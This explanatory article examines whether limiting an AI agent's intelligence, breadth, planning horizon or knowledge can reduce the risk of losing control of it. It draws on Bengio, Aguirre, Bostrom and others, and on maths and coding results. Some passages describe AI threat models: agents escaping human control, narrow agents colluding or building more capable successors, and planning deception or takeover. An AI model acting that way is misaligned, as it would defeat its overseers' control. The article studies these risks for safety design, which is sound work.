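# Narrow and capability-limited AI agents: limiting intelligence instead of agency

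## What it means to limit intelligence instead of agency

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs and self-driving cars are agents, and so is a language model with access to someone's mailbox and an instruction to book a flight. The chess program can only play chess, but the language model can also write code, translate and explain chemistry, because its developers trained it on a large share of everything people have written. A model like this, which is competent across most domains, is called a general model. A narrow agent also acts in pursuit of goals, but it is competent in only one domain or a few.

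Many AI researchers worry that a capable agent with badly chosen goals could escape human control. To reduce this risk, a developer can remove the goals and build a system that only answers questions, or restrict the agent's actions, for instance by denying it internet access. The remaining option is to keep the goals and actions but limit the agent's intelligence, so that it can do its job but lacks the reasoning ability or knowledge to do much harm outside it. Any deliberate bound on an agent's intelligence is a capability limit.

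### The three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest argument that limiting intelligence could be enough, although it goes on to recommend a different approach. It divides agency into three "pillars", building on frameworks it credits to the researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

Affordances are the actions a system can take, such as sending messages, running code or moving a robot. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Removing all of an AI's affordances is hard, because even a program on a sealed computer can influence the operators who read its output. Internet access alone provides many affordances, since the head of an organisation could do the whole job remotely.

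Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer some outcomes and act to bring them about. A chess program is goal-directed because it ranks winning above losing. An image classifier that only learns to match the frequencies in its data is not. It does acquire a preference of a sort if its developers give one class twice the weight of another. On this view, a language model trained only on human text has no goals either. It gets them when developers train it further on human ratings of its answers, or when someone writes a goal into its instructions.

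Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge, reason with it and use it to choose actions.

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and conclude that eliminating any one would deal with most categories of loss-of-control risk. That follows if a pillar can be removed entirely, but they also say that each is a matter of degree, and a useful narrow agent needs some intelligence. How much intelligence is safe must depend on the other two pillars. A system that runs a power grid needs less intelligence to cause a disaster than one that can only print text. The paper doesn't say how far a builder should reduce any of the three.

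The claim also covers loss of control and nothing else. A narrow agent that designs poisons for a poisoner is under perfect human control.

Bengio and colleagues' design, Scientist AI, keeps intelligence high and limits the other two pillars of agency. One part generates theories that would explain the available observations, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true. The system has no lasting goals, and its only "action" is to output probabilities. Removing one pillar might be enough, but they restrict two because they consider redundancy essential when agency comes in degrees. In their conclusion, they call building less general AI an "obvious approach" but prefer to keep the benefits of general intelligence and do without the goals.

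Bengio and colleagues also make a case for narrow agents. Specialised systems already beat people at predicting protein structures and playing chess, and are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape. To make more such systems, they suggest having a safe, non-agentic general model write synthetic training data in one chosen domain, then training a narrow AI on that data alone. If the domain leaves out skills such as persuasion and hacking, they expect "strong assurances" that the narrow AI could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. But they allow that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, and that one might find a way to build a more capable version of itself. They grant that narrowness cannot remove the risk entirely, and suggest also restricting a narrow agent's affordances to its domain and having a non-agentic AI check its proposed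 actions. They argue for this approach but did not test it by building a narrow agent and trying to make it misbehave.

One point in favour of limiting intelligence is that missing competence is harder to restore than missing goals, provided that the competence really is missing and nobody connects a second, more capable model. The paper proposing Scientist AI doesn't draw this conclusion, but it concedes that a user could turn the system into an agent with a simple program that keeps asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Goals and affordances are therefore easy to add back, whereas a chess engine in the same loop would still only play chess.

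### Breadth and skill as separate properties

Physics professor Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). His autonomy covers roughly what Bengio and colleagues split into affordances and goal-directedness. Aguirre divides their single pillar of intelligence into two properties, how many things a system can do and how well it does them.

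In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives examples of systems with only one of his three properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general, but neither autonomous nor especially capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable, but narrow and easy to control. Aguirre considers these the least problematic kinds of AI. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but also more dangerous, and he expects managing them to take major effort.

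Bengio's and Aguirre's divisions lead to different judgments of a narrow agent, such as a car that drives itself better than any human driver. Its developers have sharply limited one of Bengio's pillars, which should rule out most ways of losing control of it. But it has two of Aguirre's three properties, which puts it in the middle band of risk. Aguirre's division is more useful for assessing a real system, because "narrow" and "weak" are different things and a single scale of intelligence doesn't distinguish them. Google DeepMind's scheme for grading progress towards general AI also separates them, with performance on one axis and generality on the other, according to a summary by ESSEC Metalab.

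Aguirre also explains why narrowness appeals to anyone who has to vouch for a system. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess, so an assessor can list what it might do. Nobody can write such a list for a general model, because its scope is uncertain too. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it picked up many abilities that they neither predicted nor intended.

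### How developers make a model and where they can limit it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out more or less random. Training adjusts them using a score, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing.

Suppose the task is to label photographs, and the network gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of 0.25. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If the probability rose to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.69. The training program calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂*w*, where L is the loss and η is a small step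 size. The program repeats this a huge number of times, moving to the next photograph each time.

Language models learn in the same way, but they predict the next fragment of text instead of a label. Aguirre points out that doing this well takes many different abilities, because the text includes proofs, recipes, legal arguments and computer code. A narrow objective therefore does not make a model narrow when the data are broad. People sometimes call language models narrow AI based on their training objective, which is misleading for this reason.

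After this stage, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and learns from rewards given by people or a program instead of from correct answers.

Training leaves no labelled compartments behind. There are billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and no engineer can open the file, find virology and delete it. Developers have to go about it indirectly, and they can do so at several points:

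- Data filtering happens before training. The developer removes material on a subject from the data, so that the model has less chance to learn it.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can sharpen a model for one job. It can also bring back abilities that somebody else took out.
- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a particular ability or body of knowledge. The subject to lose is the forget domain, and everything the model should keep is the retain domain.
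- Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, usually the parts that seem to matter least for the job in hand, and some retraining normally follows to repair the damage.
- Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The loss measures how far the new model's answers are from the old model's. If the new model starts from scratch and only ever sees answers about one domain, it has little occasion to learn the rest.

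How much data, computing or money it takes to undo a limit by fine-tuning is the limit's tamper resistance.

An agent built on a language model also has a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated calls. In Aguirre's example, one copy of a model drafts several solutions to a mathematics problem, a second checks them, and a third combines the results into an explanation. The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but the agent can solve problems that a single call would get wrong, so testing the model alone is not enough to measure what the agent can do.

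### Four kinds of limit

Developers can limit an agent's intelligence by restricting its breadth (how many domains it is competent in), its level (how good it is in those domains), its planning horizon (how many dependent steps ahead it can plan) or its knowledge (which subjects it has learned). Four systems show that these dimensions are largely independent.

| System | Breadth | Level | Planning horizon | Knowledge |
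|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Superhuman | Many moves, all of them in chess | Chess only |
| Small language model | Most subjects | Low | Short, because errors pile up | Wide and thin |
| One-step controller | One device | Can be very precise | One step | Its device only |
| Large general model trained without virology | Most subjects | High | Long | One subject missing |

A one-step controller is like a heating system that, every minute, picks the setting that will bring the room closest to the right temperature a minute later. It may have an excellent model of the room, but it never accepts a worse temperature in the next minute to get a better one over the next hour. A plan to deceive or outmanoeuvre anyone consists mostly of this kind of trade-off.

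A developer can limit an agent's breadth, level, planning horizon or knowledge and leave the others roughly unchanged, because each depends on different design choices. Breadth depends mostly on the range of tasks and data in training. Level depends on the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training. The planning horizon depends on how far ahead the agent searches, the period over which training rewards it, and how many steps the scaffold allows before a person steps in. Knowledge depends on what was in the data.

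Intelligence and agency can be separated only roughly, because an agent's planning horizon depends partly on its skill. Aguirre observes that an agent doing a task of 20 steps, all of which have to be right, must get each step right about 97% of the time to succeed in half its attempts (0.97 to the power of 20 is 0.54). By the same calculation, an agent with 97% reliability per step has an even chance of completing about 23 steps, and one with 99% reliability has an even chance of completing about 69. An increase of two percentage points triples the horizon, even though nobody set out to lengthen it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches its own, which real agents sometimes do, but greater reliability per step still lengthens the horizon.

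A short horizon that comes from clumsiness disappears when the model improves, so it is not a capability limit in the sense used here. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's Claude matched good programmers on jobs of a few hours but fell behind on longer ones. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Breadth and knowledge are the pair most often confused. A chess engine and a general model trained without virology both lack knowledge of viruses. The chess engine can do nothing with a virology textbook, but the general model can read one, connect it with the biology and chemistry it already has, and start answering questions. Intelligence, as defined above, includes the ability to acquire knowledge, and removing a subject from the training data leaves that ability almost intact.

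The three-pillar argument therefore gives very little support for using knowledge limits to prevent loss of control. These limits may still be worth having for other reasons, such as keeping a dangerous recipe from a careless or malicious user. Most experiments on capability limits test knowledge limits, and few test limits on general intelligence. Showing that a model has forgotten virology provides almost no evidence about whether the same model could plan an escape.

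### Earlier proposals

The idea of limiting an AI's intelligence predates today's AI agents. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "stunting" and described doing it with slow hardware, reduced memory or restricted data. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, Bostrom thought that an AI stunted too much would be just another dumb piece of software, while one stunted too little would overcome its limits. He also doubted that restricting data would work, because a dataset that looks narrow to us can have implications we have not noticed. An AI given only facts about peptide chemistry, for example, might still infer a good deal about the rest of the world. This objection is much weaker for a system with low intelligence than for a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that stunting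 may only delay the problem, since a less careful developer can overtake the stunted AI with an unstunted one.

Bostrom also described something close to a short planning horizon. In his example, the AI values only certain reward tokens. The next token is worth 99% of all the value it could ever obtain, the one after that 99% of what remains, and so on. Disobeying carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and obeying carries less than 1%. Even if disobedience secured every later token for certain, it would be worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.980 of the maximum. Obedience is worth about 0.990, so the AI obeys. Bostrom rightly classed this as an incentive and not as stunting, because such an AI may be able to plan for decades but have nothing to gain by it, and any such ability would remain if the incentive failed.

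Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to put numbers on a limit to an AI's level of intelligence. To keep a general AI no more capable than an average person, they proposed caps on storage, working memory and processing speed, along with built-in human biases. The planning fallacy, for example, was supposed to stop the AI from successfully planning a takeover, although people with that bias have organised many coups. They judged more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because an AI with that much could store most of Wikipedia. But a language model with ten billion weights fits into 10 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so that cap would not exclude general models.

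They acknowledged that limiting hardware controls an AI's speed but not the quality of its thought, and that an AI with better algorithms than the brain's could do more with fewer operations. They also acknowledged that it might prove impossible to build a generally intelligent system under such heavy constraints. Their paper reports no experiments. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) later treated artificial stupidity as a separate safety paradigm, in which regulators would monitor intelligence, meaning performance across tasks.

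Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused on the breadth of an AI system's abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had been picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals, when actual AI systems are products that perform tasks. He expected more and more of these services, including some that develop new services, until together they could do anything a general intelligence could. Agents would be one type of product among many, and progress would not depend on them. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he explained that the "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of the "general" in AGI. Generality comes from the whole collection of services and the process that keeps adding to it, so no single service needs to be general. This requires difficult jobs to be divisible into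 pieces that narrow systems can do well.

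## Whether coding, mathematics and science need general intelligence

AI's record in science, mathematics and programming gives some idea of which jobs divide up in the way Drexler's picture requires, but it is harder to interpret because people call two different kinds of system "specialised". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from protein data and can do nothing else. Others are general models that a developer has trained further on one subject. These may be excellent at that subject, but they keep much of their general ability, so only systems like AlphaFold are narrow in the sense that matters for safety.

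### Science

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 for how close its predicted amino acid positions were to the real ones, which is roughly as accurate as laboratory methods. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 known structures and on databases of protein sequences.

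Weather forecasting is a similar case. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) presents GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of weather records. GraphCast beat the leading European forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

Both tasks have a fixed kind of input and output, a large archive of correct answers and an agreed way to score a prediction. A task with all three is a good candidate for a narrow system, and knowing some law or French would not obviously help with it.

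Most of a scientist's job isn't like that. Somebody has to decide which protein is worth studying, notice when a prediction conflicts with what biologists know about the cell, plan an experiment and, if it fails, work out why. This takes chemistry, statistics, knowledge of the literature and some idea of what the laboratory can afford. People do this work, often with help from general models.

AlphaFold is also a tool, not an agent. It answers a biologist's question and has no further aim. Its success is good evidence that a narrow system can make superhuman predictions, but very weak evidence that one could run a research programme. Bengio and colleagues argue that planning research doesn't need an agent either, because researchers can use a system's probabilistic predictions to design experiments. But the system they propose has broad knowledge, so on their view science may need general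 intelligence without needing a general agent. A builder could use narrow systems for the predictions and leave the planning to people or to a general model that only answers questions.

### Mathematics

Google DeepMind tried a specialised approach and a general one on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a year apart. The contest sets school students six problems worth seven points each. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems together solved four of the 2024 problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

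One of the two, AlphaProof, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof searches over possible steps, and every proof that passes Lean's check becomes training data, which makes it better at finding the next one. DeepMind trained it this way for weeks on millions of problems. It kept training during the contest, on variations of the contest problems it had generated.

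The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, combines a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts by fixed rules. It solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People first had to translate all the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

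A year later, DeepMind used an advanced version of its general model, Gemini. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It worked in ordinary language from the official problem statements and kept to the students' time limit. OpenAI also announced five correct solutions that year. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had not officially entered. Three former medallists graded its answers instead. GDN Online described both companies' systems as general-purpose reasoning models.

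The results from the two years don't clearly show that general intelligence beat specialisation, because both systems combined the two. AlphaProof started from a pre-trained language model and practised on about a million problems that a version of Gemini had translated into Lean. (This is close to the suggestion by Bengio and colleagues that a general model should write the training data for a narrow one.) The 2025 model had extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to consult and some tips on olympiad problems. The problems also differed between the years, AI had improved for a year in the meantime, and the seven-point gap is equal to one problem. The better evidence for generality is that the 2025 model needed no human translator and far less time.

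Specialised provers still exist. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists AxiomProver in its timeline for January 2026. The system solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

In 2026, general models moved from contest problems to open problems. In July, OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem in graph theory. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a user told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem, and it produced a proof after one. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Others had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). By September, OpenAI's Astra had produced results in six fields,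 from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography (Axios, 2026, *AI is changing math*). A single model was therefore producing research across much of mathematics.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has far-reaching consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The communities of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

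Claude is a general model, but Alpöge may have used a version with extra mathematical training to find the proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement did not specify the version. In earlier work on the hypothesis, Anthropic had used an unreleased research version, which raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

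He also contributed a great deal. By his own account, he steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude made rapid progress near the end. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That may be right for this proof, but it is less convincing as a general view of AI in mathematics because, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture on its own.

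General models have also taken over some of the work of formalising mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic described how Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which means turning the existing proof into a form that a computer can check. Only the verification was new. Two years earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate even the statements of the contest problems into formal language. Anthropic hopes that easier formalisation will reduce the work of evaluating the many new proofs that AI produces.

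These results show that general models aren't too shallow for serious mathematics, but not that serious mathematics needs general intelligence. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test (comment in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract domains, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

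The two accounts differ on how far the ability will spread, but mathematics is a favourable case on both. A computer can check a proof, so a developer can train a model on an almost unlimited supply of problems without a person grading the answers. This helped AlphaProof as much as any general model.

Checking a proof is a very narrow job, which ordinary programs do without any intelligence. But someone has to make sure that the program is checking the right theorem. For the Riemann proof, experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved it. A narrow prover would leave this work to people, along with choosing problems and explaining why the answers matter.

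### Coding

DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, was close to a pure coding model. DeepMind trained it on public source code and then on problems from programming contests. For each problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs and used hand-written rules to choose ten to submit. It did about as well as the average contestant. In 2023, DeepMind switched to a version of Gemini for AlphaCode 2, which did better than about 85% of contestants.

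OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains the best-known comparison between specialised and general systems in coding. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It trained a copy further on programming and gave it a hand-built strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a school contest with six problems worth 100 points each. The resulting system, o1-ioi, split each problem into its subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then generated test inputs, grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups to decide which programs to submit, within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

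On Codeforces, a website that rates programmers much as chess players are rated, o1 reached 1,673. The extra training raised this to 1,807, and the full hand-built strategy raised it to 2,214, better than 98% of competitors. A later general model, o3, reached 2,724 without that strategy.

The IOI results were similar. In the live 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points; a gold medal required about 360. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same submission limit. During training, o3 had learned part of the strategy without anyone programming it in. When answers were hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of the faster one.

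OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the hand-built strategy unnecessary. The result does show that years of contest engineering can lose its value when a better general model arrives. But specialisation also helped a lot when the model was held fixed, raising o1's rating by 541 points. The newer o3 scored another 510 points above the specialised o1, but it had much more training compute, and OpenAI didn't test a version of o3 with the contest strategy added. The experiment therefore doesn't show how good a specialist with o3's training compute would have been.

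Hand-built strategies also remained useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to get a gold-medal score on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. In the same year, a version of Gemini reached gold level at the World Finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. It solved one problem that no team solved, according to Breuer (2025) in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

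A more recent study makes a stronger case for specialisation. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of Nvidia's general models further on contest problems. The smaller, Nano, has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each fragment of text. The larger, Ultra, uses 55 billion per fragment. The table gives their scores with one attempt per problem, alongside those of GLM-5.2, the strongest general model in the comparison on two of the three tests. LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of difficult contest problems.

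| Model | Kind | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Small, general | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | Small, with contest training | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra | Large, general | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | Large, with contest training | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Large, general | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Contest training brought the small model from far behind Ultra to about level with it. Nano-CC is slightly ahead of Ultra on the IOI problems and slightly behind on the other two sets. It is also much cheaper to run, because the cost of running a model depends largely on how many weights it uses at a time, and Nano-CC uses far fewer. Nano-CC still falls well short of GLM-5.2.

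Most of Nano-CC's skill also came from another general model. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added less than two points. With reinforcement learning alone, the score after 30 steps was 24.9%. Because Nano-CC is a small general model that learned from a larger one, its results don't show how well a model trained only on code could do. All ten models in the comparison are general models or started out as general models.

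For the IOI in August 2026, Ficek and colleagues prepared a special version of Ultra-CC and ran it during the contest, under the same time limits and ban on internet access as the students. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The system used up to 760 Nvidia chips, and its scaffold generated hundreds of programs for each problem, submitted ten at a time and used the scores to improve the next batch. To fit in more attempts, the researchers compressed the model, which made it 3.7 times as fast but cut its success rate on single attempts at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. A developer can make up for a weaker model with more attempts whenever something can score them, which matters for anyone who wants to limit an agent's level.

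#### From contests to software jobs

A contest problem has a precise statement, fits in one file and comes with hidden tests that determine whether a solution is right. Software tasks rarely have all three features. In its paper, OpenAI also tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects that use common web frameworks. These projects have no public tests, so a strategy like o1-ioi's would have nothing to filter its programs with. o1 completed 63.92% of the projects on its first attempt.

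The paper's other software test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real faults in existing programs. Without any specialised strategy, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. The reasoning ability that helped in contests therefore also helped in repairing software, while the rules for choosing IOI submissions could not be expected to help there.

Even this test is tidier than real work. People removed the tasks whose descriptions were too vague, but programmers get vague descriptions every day. Someone who asks for a payroll system may forget to mention overtime. An agent won't notice the omission unless it knows how payroll works and, in many places, something about employment law. Writing the code may be easier to hand to a narrow system than the rest of the job, which includes reading documentation, asking sensible questions, and guessing which parts of an old program other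 people depend on.

How much breadth a coding agent needs therefore depends on who does the rest. If a person specifies each function exactly and supplies the tests, an agent can do useful work while knowing little about the world. If the agent deals directly with customers, it needs to know about their business. A builder may be able to choose between these arrangements, and should do so before deciding that the job requires a general model. (A coding agent can be dangerous in either case, since the same skill is useful for breaking into computers.)

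### Whether generality is necessary or just cheaper

In mathematics and coding, the strongest systems are now general models or were built from them. This may be because hard problems in these fields need broad knowledge and reasoning. It may also be because a company can sell a general model to programmers, lawyers and students, and so can afford to spend far more on it than on a model for mathematicians alone. The general model could then be the best at mathematics even if its knowledge of law and literature didn't help.

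The same economics affects specialised systems. Ficek and colleagues could start from models that Nvidia had already trained at great expense, and had little reason to repeat that work with narrower data. There have therefore been few serious attempts to build an excellent coding model that has no knowledge of other subjects, which isn't evidence that it can't be done.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by training two networks of the same size and design with the same total amount of computing. One could be trained only on mathematics, for example, and the other on a broad mixture that included it. If the narrow network did as well on new and difficult mathematics problems, generality would be a matter of cost and convenience. If it fell behind, and the gap widened as the problems got harder, broad training would be contributing to mathematical ability.

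Even this comparison's result for mathematics might be a poor guide to other jobs. Developers would run out of human-written mathematics to train the narrow network on long before they had used a modern training budget, so they would have to generate more, as DeepMind did for AlphaProof. They could do that for formal proofs and for programs with tests, but hardly for conversations with customers.

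A simpler comparison is to train two networks on the same specialised data after giving only one of them general training. Rozière and colleagues did this in *Code Llama* (2023) with two copies of a 7-billion-weight network. They trained the first from scratch on 500 billion fragments of text, mostly code. The second got the same data after Meta had trained it on 2 trillion fragments of mostly general text. The second copy reached the first's final loss about halfway through its training on code, and its lead was still growing at the end.

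That is evidence that breadth helps with coding. But the general training used about four times as much computing as the code training, and the copy that started from scratch got no extra training to make up the difference. With five times as much code to learn from, it might have caught up. The experiment also measured how well the networks predicted code, which is only a rough guide to whether they could complete a software job.

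A third kind of comparison holds the cost of running the finished model fixed. The results for Nano and Nano-CC come close to this, because the two models are the same size. Contest training more than doubled the scores. This may be the most relevant comparison for someone choosing a model to deploy. It favours specialised training, but doesn't show whether the underlying general training was necessary.

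The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of work. Protein structure prediction does not need general intelligence. Proving formal theorems probably doesn't need it in principle, given what AlphaProof achieved with search and automatic checking, although general models currently do it better. Software projects and scientific research seem to need broad abilities for the parts that nobody has specified in advance. It is much less certain that a single agent needs all of these abilities, because people or other systems can supply some of them.

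A narrow system doesn't have to beat the best general model to be useful. A hospital that wants software to schedule its operating theatres needs a system that schedules well enough, and a builder can test that directly by running a narrow candidate on a few hundred real cases, including the awkward ones. If most failures come from scheduling mistakes, more specialised training may fix them. If they come from things outside the schedule, such as a surgeon's note that a patient is afraid of waiting alone, the builder has to pass those cases to a person or accept a broader model.

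### The case for small models in agents

The economic argument for general models is about the cost of training, but the cost of running them can favour specialisation. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) observe that most agents send every request to one large general model, although the requests are often simple. An agent that handles invoices, for example, may mostly extract dates and amounts and put them into a standard form. They argue that small models should do most of this work, and outline a procedure for moving an existing agent over to them, in which the developer records the agent's requests, groups similar ones and fine-tunes a small model for each group.

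The computing needed to produce a fragment of text is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use, so a model like Nano, which uses 3 billion, needs about an eighteenth as much computing as one like Ultra, which uses 55 billion.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, largely agrees. Much of an agent's work is calling tools and producing output in a fixed format, and the survey finds that delays often come from coordinating these steps and moving data, not from a lack of general knowledge. It recommends using small models by default and a large one only for the hardest cases.

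One objection is that the price of a request depends on more than the computing it uses. A large provider can keep its machines busy all day with requests from thousands of customers, while a company running a dozen small models of its own may leave its hardware idle most of the time. The company also has to test and update each model. Small models are therefore more attractive to organisations with a steady stream of similar requests than to a business whose agent handles constantly changing tasks.

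Reliability is a more serious problem because errors add up over a long job, as in Aguirre's calculation. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 82% of 20-step jobs, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only about 36%. A company could easily lose more on the failed jobs than it saved on computing.

With a good check on each step, an agent can try a small model first and use a large one only when the small one fails. Suppose that the small model costs 1 unit per request, the large one costs 18, and the small model succeeds nine times out of ten. If the agent detects every failure and sends only those requests to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 18, or 2.8 units, which is less than a sixth of the cost of using the large model throughout. If the agent can't detect failures, it will return the small model's wrong answers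 along with its right ones. Small models therefore suit work with a reliable check, which is also where narrow training has been most successful.

The safety case for small models is weaker than it looks. A small language model is limited more in how capable it is than in how many subjects it covers, and fine-tuning it to read invoices doesn't necessarily remove its knowledge of other subjects. Keeping a large model in reserve weakens the limit further, because the agent can then draw on the large model's general abilities. The survey proposes sending the large model the cases that need complex reasoning or safety-critical judgement, which are the ones where a builder would most want the limit to hold. A builder who chooses small models for safety, and not just to save money, should send those cases to a person.

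## Why broad training helps narrow skills

In the Code Llama experiment, general training helped a network learn code faster, but it was unclear why. One possibility is that difficult skills depend on simpler ones, and that data from a narrow domain mostly show the difficult skills and rarely the simpler ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduces a task that isolates this effect.

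### A skill that networks learned only through its parts

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, 1011 has parity 1 and 1001 has parity 0. In the task, a network receives 64 random bits and has to give the parity of some of them. It has to learn which bits matter from examples with correct answers.

The bits that matter form four groups of four. Four additional control bits indicate which groups to include. If only the first control bit is on, the answer is the parity of the four bits in the first group. If all four are on, it is the parity of all 16.

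Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on this task using equal numbers of five kinds of example: each of the four groups alone, and the combination of all four. Of these networks, 27 learned the combination within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on only the combination, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The broader training worked better even though only a fifth of its examples showed the combination.

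The parity of 16 bits is so hard to learn because finding only some of the positions doesn't improve a network's predictions. Even if the network has found 15 of the 16, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and can reverse the answer, so the network still does no better than chance. Training works through small changes that each reduce the loss a little, and here almost no small change does. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Networks don't try these one at a time, but the difference gives an idea of how much harder it is to learn the parity of 16 bits than of four.

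Learning the groups first makes the problem manageable:

1. The examples with one control bit on teach the network the parity of each group, which is a four-bit problem.
2. The network can then calculate four intermediate results, one per group. For some input these might be 1, 0, 1 and 1.
3. The parity of all 16 bits is the parity of these four results, because the total number of ones is odd exactly when an odd number of groups have an odd count. Three groups do in this case, so the answer is 1.
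4. To learn the combination, the network only has to learn the parity of four values that it already has. It never has to find 16 unknown positions at once.

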